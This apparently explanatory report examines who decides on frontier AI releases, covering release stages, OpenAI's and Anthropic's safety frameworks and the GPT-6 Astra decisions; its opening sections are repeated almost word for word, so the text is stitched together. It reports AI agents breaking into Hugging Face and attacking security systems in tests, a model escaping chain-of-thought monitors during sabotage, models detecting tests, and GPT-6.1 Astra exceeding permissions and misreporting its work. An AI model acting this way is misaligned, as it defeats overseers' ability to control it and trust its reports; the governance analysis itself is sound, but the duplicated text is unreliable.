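# Who decides on the release of frontier AI models, and what the reviewing bodies make public

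## What is decided when a frontier model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and sell access to them. For each model, they must decide whether to release it, when, to whom and under what safeguards. These release decisions matter because a very capable model may help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, and may act in ways its developer never intended.

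A developer releases a frontier model through several decisions, sometimes months apart, although people usually speak of release as a single event on launch day. Each decision gives more people access to the model and leaves less that the company can undo. News coverage often conflates these decisions. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay about delays at his company. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of the next one. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, mentioned only the training delay and added that customers would keep the models they already had. A company can postpone training a future model while still selling its current ones,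 so a report that a developer has "paused" is ambiguous unless it specifies what was paused.

### The stages of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), the usual reference for the options, sorts AI systems into six levels of access, from fully closed (nobody outside the developer can use the system) to fully open (anyone can download the model and everything that went into it, including the training data). A frontier developer effectively has four choices: internal use, access for selected partners, general access, and publication of the weights.

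The company's own employees are the first to use a new model. At this stage, OpenAI's staff can connect a model to the wider internet, their Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of an OpenAI safety post. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers use it too.

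A company can switch off an internally deployed model at any moment, but it cannot so easily undo what the model has already done. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the training data of its successors, and those flaws would remain after the model was withdrawn. Outsiders know less about internal deployment than about any other stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that its governance "appears absent", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still listed it among the field's unsolved problems. OpenAI has since stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it is released outside the company.

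Next the developer may admit a few partners, typically companies or researchers who have signed a contract. The partners send requests to the model, which stays on servers that the developer controls. Shevlane called this arrangement "structured access". According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it lets the developer enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. If a problem turns up, the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption, which is why *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group and expanding it. But Solaiman points out that users share passwords and screens, and that the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company opened it to users on a hosted service in 2022.

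General access means that anyone who signs up can use the model, either in a product such as a chatbot or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to it. The developer still holds the weights, so it can limit how much each customer uses, add filters or withdraw the model. But withdrawing it is expensive once customers have built products and habits around it, and doesn't undo harm that users have already caused. Anthropic warned of the expense in its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. It said that some capabilities may come to light only after deployment and that it might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).

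The last stage is publishing the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. The developer can delete the file from its own site but not the copies others have made, so this step cannot be undone. Solaiman notes that downloadable models are hard to track and that users can weaken or disable controls such as content filters. She also notes that open models let many more people study and audit a system, and keep power from concentrating in the few companies able to build one. Those who want both benefits tend to favour releasing the weights last. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed starting with research papers, then offering an API, then releasing the weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* would allow the last step only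 if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, but without anyone having decided to do so. This is one reason security keeps coming up in discussions of release. Rojas reported that Amodei gave better protection of the weights as a purpose of Anthropic's delay.

### What goes into the decision

A developer collects four kinds of safety evidence. One is capability tests, which measure what a model could do if misused or acting on its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, defines three tiers of cyber capability. A model in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Direct tests of such abilities are slow and costly, so OpenAI first runs automated evaluations as proxies.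 A low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so human experts and outside testers then look more closely. OpenAI treats a single round of results as a lower bound, because users with better tools may later get more out of the same model. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

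Safeguard tests check whether a model's filters, monitors and access rules hold up under attack. These safeguards often fail. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on models already on sale. Testing before release gives the developer a chance to fix weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe how British and American government testers got access to unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found ways around them, and how the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards.

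A model can behave worse than its predecessor even if its knowledge is no more dangerous. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer intends and stays within its permissions. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. Alignment is probably the hardest thing to test, since a model may notice that it is being tested. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors this significantly limits its ability to assess safety.

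In the remaining kind of review, outside specialist organisations examine the model or the developer's own tests. OpenAI has agreements with four of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

No formula turns all this into a yes or a no. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly judge each risk separately and often don't specify how to combine the risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should stop a release. OpenAI describes its finding on whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment". I don't expect any test to replace judgment here, but relying on it leaves room for other considerations to influence the decision.

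## What is decided when a frontier model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and sell access to them. For each model, the company makes a release decision, which covers whether to make the model available, when, to whom and under what safeguards. The decision matters because a very capable model may help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, and may also act in ways its developer did not intend.

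Releasing a frontier model involves several decisions, sometimes months apart, though people usually speak of it as a single event. Each decision gives more people access to the model and leaves less that the developer can undo. News coverage often fails to distinguish between these decisions. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay about delays at his company. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and had also put off early training of the next one. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) mentioned only the training delay and added that customers would keep the models they already had. A company can postpone training a future model while still selling its current ones, so a report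 that a developer has "paused" is ambiguous unless it specifies which activity has stopped.

### The stages of release

In a commonly used classification, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems into six levels of access, from fully closed (nobody outside the developer can use the system) to fully open (anyone can download the model and everything that went into it, including the training data). A frontier developer has four main options: internal use, access for selected partners, general access, and publication of the weights.

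The company's own employees use the model first, and the model gains access to company systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of an OpenAI safety post, reports that OpenAI's staff can at this stage connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers also use it.

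A company can switch off a model it has deployed internally, but it cannot so easily undo what the model has already done. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the training data of its successors, and those flaws could outlast the model itself. Outsiders know least about this stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still listed it as an open problem. OpenAI has since stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external deployment.

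Next the developer may admit a few partners, typically companies or researchers who have signed a contract. The model stays on servers that the developer controls, and the partners send it requests. The researcher Shevlane introduced this arrangement as "structured access". As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it, the arrangement lets the developer enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. The developer can also update or shut down every copy with little disruption if a problem turns up, which is why *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes starting with a small group of users and then expanding it. Outsiders do still gain access. Solaiman points out that users share passwords and screens, and that the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company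 opened it as a hosted service in 2022.

General access means that anyone who signs up can use the model, either in a product such as a chatbot or through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer still holds the weights, so it can limit how much each customer uses, add filters or withdraw the model. But withdrawal is expensive once customers have come to rely on the model, and it doesn't undo harm that users have already caused. Anthropic acknowledged the expense in its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning that some capabilities may come to light only after deployment and that it might then have to "withdraw, retrain,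 or modify deployed models at significant expense".

The last stage is publishing the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, alter it and pass it on. The developer can delete the file from its own site but not the copies, so nobody can undo this step. Solaiman notes that downloadable models are hard to track and that users can weaken or disable controls such as content filters. She also makes a serious case for open models: they let many more people study and audit a system, and they keep power from concentrating in the few companies able to build one. Those who want both benefits tend to put the weights at the end of a sequence. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing research papers first, then an API, then the weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* reserves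 the last step for developers who are confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

Theft of a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, though no one at the company has decided to release them. This is one reason security often comes up in discussions of release. Rojas reported that Amodei gave better protection of the weights as a purpose of Anthropic's delay.

### What goes into the decision

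A developer collects four kinds of safety evidence. One is capability tests, which measure what a model could do if misused or acting on its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, sets three tiers of cyber capability. One sign of the top tier is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations as proxies for these abilities. Some can help show that a model has not crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so the company also uses human experts and outside testers. OpenAI treats a single round of results as a lower bound, because users with better tools may later get more out of the same model. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it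 had.

Safeguard tests check whether the filters, monitors and access rules hold up under attack. They often fail. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on models already in use. Testing before release gives the developer a chance to fix weaknesses first. Charnock and colleagues report that British and American government testers got access to unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found ways around them. The companies then used the findings to strengthen their defences.

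Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer intends and stays within what it has permission to do. A new model can do worse on them than its predecessor even if it is no more knowledgeable. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. Alignment is probably the hardest of these things to test, since a model may detect that it is being tested. Anthropic told prospective investors that this significantly limits its ability to assess safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

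The rest are outside reviews, in which specialist organisations examine the model or the developer's own tests. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI has agreements with four such organisations.

No formula turns all this into a release decision. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly judge each risk separately and often don't specify how to add the risks up. It is unclear even whether one unacceptable risk should stop a release. OpenAI describes its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment". Some judgment is unavoidable, but it leaves room for commercial considerations to influence the outcome.

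The most obvious decision is the launch date. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic told investors new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also conceded that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. A commercial licence, a contract that lets another company use, host or resell a model, gives that company a stake in the timetable. A few customers can have a lot of influence. The New Republic reported that two of them bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

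Training and running a model also require compute, or processing power. A developer commits to much of it years ahead and pays for it whether or not the model is on sale. Safety work uses the same supply. The monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August 2026 adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

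How quickly each company releases its models depends on its rivals' launches. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Solaiman, writing before the present race, thought that serious research into a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. OpenAI spread the release of its early model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019.

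Risk and commercial considerations cannot be fully separated in a release decision. OpenAI tailors its safeguards to how it plans to distribute a model, so the people who judge the risk have to know something about the commercial plan. Longer testing also delays sales of the model.

### The documents

Developers publish parts of this reasoning. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* sets out the pattern, in which developers fix the thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and are ready to pause if those safeguards are missing. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its test results and safeguards.

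A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic has produced one on sabotage, for which it shared internal material with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A safety case is the hardest of these documents to write because it has to reach a conclusion. A system card can list worrying results without explaining why the company released the model anyway. But a safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues fear that it may create a false sense of safety. In September 2026, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

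### One organisation, three roles

The developer writes all of these documents. This is a problem because the same organisation holds the evidence about a model, judges whether the risk is acceptable, and earns the revenue if the model is released. Outsiders see only what it publishes. In American aviation, by contrast, a government agency sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and the manufacturer has to meet it.

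None of this proves that companies judge badly. OpenAI did hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays" at Anthropic, according to Scripps News. But California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general accuses the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted by ITPro. The records that could confirm or refute this allegation are largely the company's own. Even when OpenAI announces that a model fell short of the required standard, the public learns very little about how strict that standard is.

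### Independence, authority and transparency

Proposals to deal with the problem usually involve a safety review body, a group that judges whether a model's risks are acceptable at a given stage of release. Such a body's independence, authority and transparency are easy to confuse. Independence depends on who appoints and pays the reviewers. Authority depends on whether they have stop power, meaning they can prevent or halt a release rather than only advise against it. Transparency is how much of the evidence and reasoning other people can check.

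Suppose a developer, Halyard, has a new model, and a university chooses three people to review it and pays them from its own funds. The reviewers read Halyard's test results, conclude that the model is too dangerous, and say so in a confidential letter to the chief executive, who releases the model anyway. This panel is independent of Halyard, but it cannot stop the release, and its findings are not public.

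Now suppose the panel consists of three Halyard vice-presidents. The chief executive appointed them and can dismiss them, and their bonuses rise with sales. Under the company's rules, no model can be released without their signatures. They have complete authority and may use it well, but they meet in private and publish nothing, so nobody outside the company would know whether they do.

Or suppose that the reviewers are ordinary employees who post every test, every result and their own verdict online. Any competent researcher can follow the argument and find the mistakes. This panel is transparent to the public, but it cannot change the decision, and Halyard launches the model whatever the verdict.

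So a company that announces a review by independent experts has answered only one of the three questions. By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group. The group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. As described there, the group is not independent of the company and cannot stop a release. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

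## How safety review works inside the companies

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's safety review in enough detail to follow a model through it. In May 2026, when it introduced a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That September, while it was rewriting the framework, the company still used the existing thresholds to decide on a release.

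### OpenAI's procedure

A review starts when OpenAI plans a deployment that might cross one of its danger thresholds and that no earlier safeguards report covers. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model meant for outside customers. It also covers any agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that is much more capable than existing systems, even if only employees will use it. A model already on sale can come back for review if OpenAI changes the conditions of use, for instance by publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

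The thresholds concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that could give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon meets the High threshold, and one that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI has committed not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

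How strict OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is depends largely on what "sufficiently minimize" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 text, praised its structure and its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it also noted that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

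The advisory group receives the evidence in two documents. One is the Capabilities Report, in which staff give the results of automated tests. Before running the tests, staff set the scores that would suggest a model is near a threshold. The group can then conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk is left. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

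The framework does not name the team that writes either report. OpenAI's Preparedness team used to test whether the company's models could help with a biological or cyber attack. OpenAI has since folded that team into other groups, according to an August 2026 Financial Times report relayed by Goryachev (2026) in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*. The tests may not have changed much, but it is now harder for outsiders to tell whose work the advisory group is reading.

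The "leadership" that can reject the group's advice is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person also accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can override the group without any special procedure. The framework also lets leadership decide without the group, so the group can't delay a launch by refusing to finish its review. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Only the board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

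This arrangement makes one identifiable person answerable for the decision and prevents a divided committee from blocking an urgent step such as pulling a model. Still, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, advises OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group in its assessment of developers, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). That would probably change less than it seems to. If leadership still appointed the group's members, a chief executive who lost an argument could choose more agreeable ones when their terms ran out, so members with a veto would need some protection.

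If leadership overrode the group's recommendation, there would be some record inside the company. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but it makes no such promise about leadership's reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report a suspected breach of the framework.

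OpenAI gives the public less information. For major deployments, it commits to publishing the tests it ran and its reasons for the decision, with redactions where it thinks necessary. The list of what it will publish does not include the advisory group's recommendation. An outsider could read a full and honest explanation of a release without learning that the company's own reviewers had opposed the release.

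The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. Previously, Fortune (2025) reported, the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". To make an adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Outsiders can check the announcement most easily, but the judgment about overall risk is much harder to check, and the people making it would be under commercial pressure from the rival's release.

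### What "may be reviewed" leaves open

In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI required safety reviews before internal use and external release. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee.

This wording is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews the reports for every deployment in scope. "May" could mean that the group now sees only some of the decisions, in which case somebody has to choose which ones. "With" is also vague. Under the framework, the group makes its own assessment and passes it up to leadership, but a determination reviewed *with* the group sounds like one that other people, whom the sentence doesn't identify, have already made and then discuss with the group.

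The word "may" could mean that the group still reviews every major release but not necessarily every smaller decision. The post covers many more decisions than the framework does, including steps taken during training, and convening a group of senior leaders for each would be impractical. This is perhaps the likelier explanation, since OpenAI was tightening its other controls at the time. But the sentence fits equally well with a review that has become optional, and OpenAI could have ruled that out by adding a few words.

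The controls on internal use are more definite. The Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI in July to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before more employees can use it as a coding agent. Automated monitors also alert staff who can stop a running workload. Some people below the chief executive can therefore stop a task inside the company, but this power does not extend to launches.

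OpenAI may extend formal review to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. An advantage of earlier review is that the company has spent less on the model and has probably not yet promised it to anyone.

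### Anthropic's policy and the February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. On paper, this is a stronger arrangement than OpenAI's because a second person has to agree. But the officer is also an employee, so how much this requirement constrains the chief executive depends on whether the officer could refuse and keep the job.

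According to Semafor, the old policy also required Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this pledge with a more flexible set of responses. A board member wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

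Suppose a model reaches the threshold in March and adequate safeguards won't be ready until June. Under the old rule, the company must stop training for three months. To continue, the executives would have to break a published promise or amend it, and either would attract attention. Under the new policy, they can consider how dangerous the model seems, what partial protections they have and what competitors are doing, and they may decide to continue. That may well be the right decision, but people outside the company couldn't point to a rule the executives had broken.

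Anthropic's reason is a serious one. If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the most capable model may end up in worse hands and the world may be no safer. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without action from regulators. Another weakness of the old rule was its heavy reliance on one measurement. When a "yes" shuts down a company's main project, the people who interpret ambiguous test results are under great pressure to find "no". A graduated response might make them more candid.

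A pledge to pause is only useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and those reasons are strongest in a close race. Every company can also point to its competitors, so all of them can relax their standards without any one of them having gone first. OpenAI's clause about rivals at least includes stated conditions.

After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still slowed down in November 2026, but because its management chose to, not because a rule required it. Management announced a six-week delay, whereas the old policy would have required the company to wait until the safeguards were ready.

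### How the published frameworks score

In December 2025, two months before Anthropic's rewrite, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that readers could dispute individual judgments.

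Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practices found among the twelve.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | who decides, who checks, what the company discloses | 20% | 75% |
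| Risk treatment | safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | all 65 criteria | 18% | 54% |

The gap between the ordinary company and the peer ceiling is widest in governance. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company could copy these roles without any advance in research. By contrast, even the peer ceiling is low for risk analysis, partly because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from frontier AI.

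Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer, for which it scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning something close to it. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI, scored zero on this criterion. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal audit. In other industries, internal auditors are employees who check whether managers followed the rules.

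Stelling and colleagues also found it hard to tell from most frameworks who makes the final decision or who could veto it. Many companies qualified their most important commitments, including commitments to pause, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several measured their risk against what competitors were doing, which the researchers feared could weaken standards across the industry. That fear applies rather directly to the reason Anthropic gave two months later.

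The researchers based these percentages on criteria adapted from a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped develop, so a company with a different but sensible system could score badly. They acknowledged that scoring involved subjective judgment and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. They also checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Anthropic's scores are for a policy it has since rewritten.

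The more serious limitation is that the study covers what companies wrote, not what they did. A company might have an excellent reviewer whom its framework never mentions, or a good procedure that managers ignore. California alleges something like the latter in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

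No court has tested the claims in California's suit against OpenAI, which concern experiments inside the company rather than decisions to release models. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

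### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decisions on two models in September 2026 allow a comparison of the written procedure with what the company announced. The larger decision concerned GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, and disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused any work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and that it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before deployment.

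If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

In August, OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra under the new controls but kept a significant number of other workloads paused. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it had also stopped certain frontier training for two weeks. On 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer. Four days later, it declared Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026).

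Whether this followed the framework depends on what counts as specifying a standard. *Path to Astra* identifies two dangers that the safeguards must cover, criminals using the model for attacks and the model taking harmful action without permission, and describes measures against both. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this specifies the standard. But the post doesn't give a level of performance that the safeguards had to reach or refer to a revised framework. OpenAI announced in the same post that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough, so outsiders didn't have the standard before OpenAI announced that the safeguards met it.

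The evidence for the Critical finding is fairly convincing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

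The case for release rested on the safeguards. In a set of attempts to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, giving models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards switched off, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

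The trap is a good idea, but it is easy to read too much into a clean score, because a model may behave well only because it has detected the test. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations, adding that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified how the trap related to the model's training. These points directly affect how much weight the results deserve, and readers would have benefited from having them on the day of release.

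On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to ordinary users with strict limits on cyber work and gave a small group of testers the advanced capabilities. Access for defenders was to widen later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI disclosed an important remaining weakness in its *Safety overview* (2026), which reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its own chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes escape the monitors.

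Someone at OpenAI therefore judged the remaining risk acceptable for a model with Critical hacking ability and imperfect monitoring. Under the framework, that person was the chief executive or a delegate, acting on a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* mentions the decision-maker or the advisory group, and both posts use "we" throughout. The group may have recommended this plan, which would fit with several weeks of delay and a staged release, or it may have asked for more time and been refused. No public evidence points to a disagreement, but the two posts would read the same if there had been one.

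### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its greater persistence did not make up for its unauthorised behaviour. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, also cited shortcomings in how the model told users about the work it had done.

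This explanation was more informative than "safety concerns", but it included none of the figures OpenAI had published for GPT-6 Astra. CBS News quotes no figure for how often the model exceeded its permissions or for what rate would have been acceptable. Jain spoke for the company about the decision but did not necessarily make it.

It isn't clear which procedure OpenAI used. As a frontier model intended for customers, GPT-6.1 Astra fell within the Preparedness Framework, so the advisory group should have received a report on it. But that framework is about severe harm, so overstepping permissions matters there mainly when a model is also capable of something very dangerous, such as attacking protected computer systems. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as its predecessor, which seems likely, the advisory group had grounds to find the safeguards inadequate. The safety systems team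 might equally have rejected the model under some ordinary launch standard before the group considered it. The release would be evidence that the formal review can stop a model in practice if the advisory group's finding had blocked it, but little evidence of that if the safety systems team had.

The decision is some evidence that OpenAI puts safety ahead of revenue, since the company went without an improved product for a time. But a manager who cared only about sales might also have held the product back, because customers don't want an agent that does things they never authorized and then describes its work badly. A harder test would be a model that customers were eager to buy and that worried only the safety reviewers. GPT-6 Astra came closer to that description, and OpenAI released it after a delay, with its most dangerous abilities restricted.

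## Board committees and trusts that can stop a release

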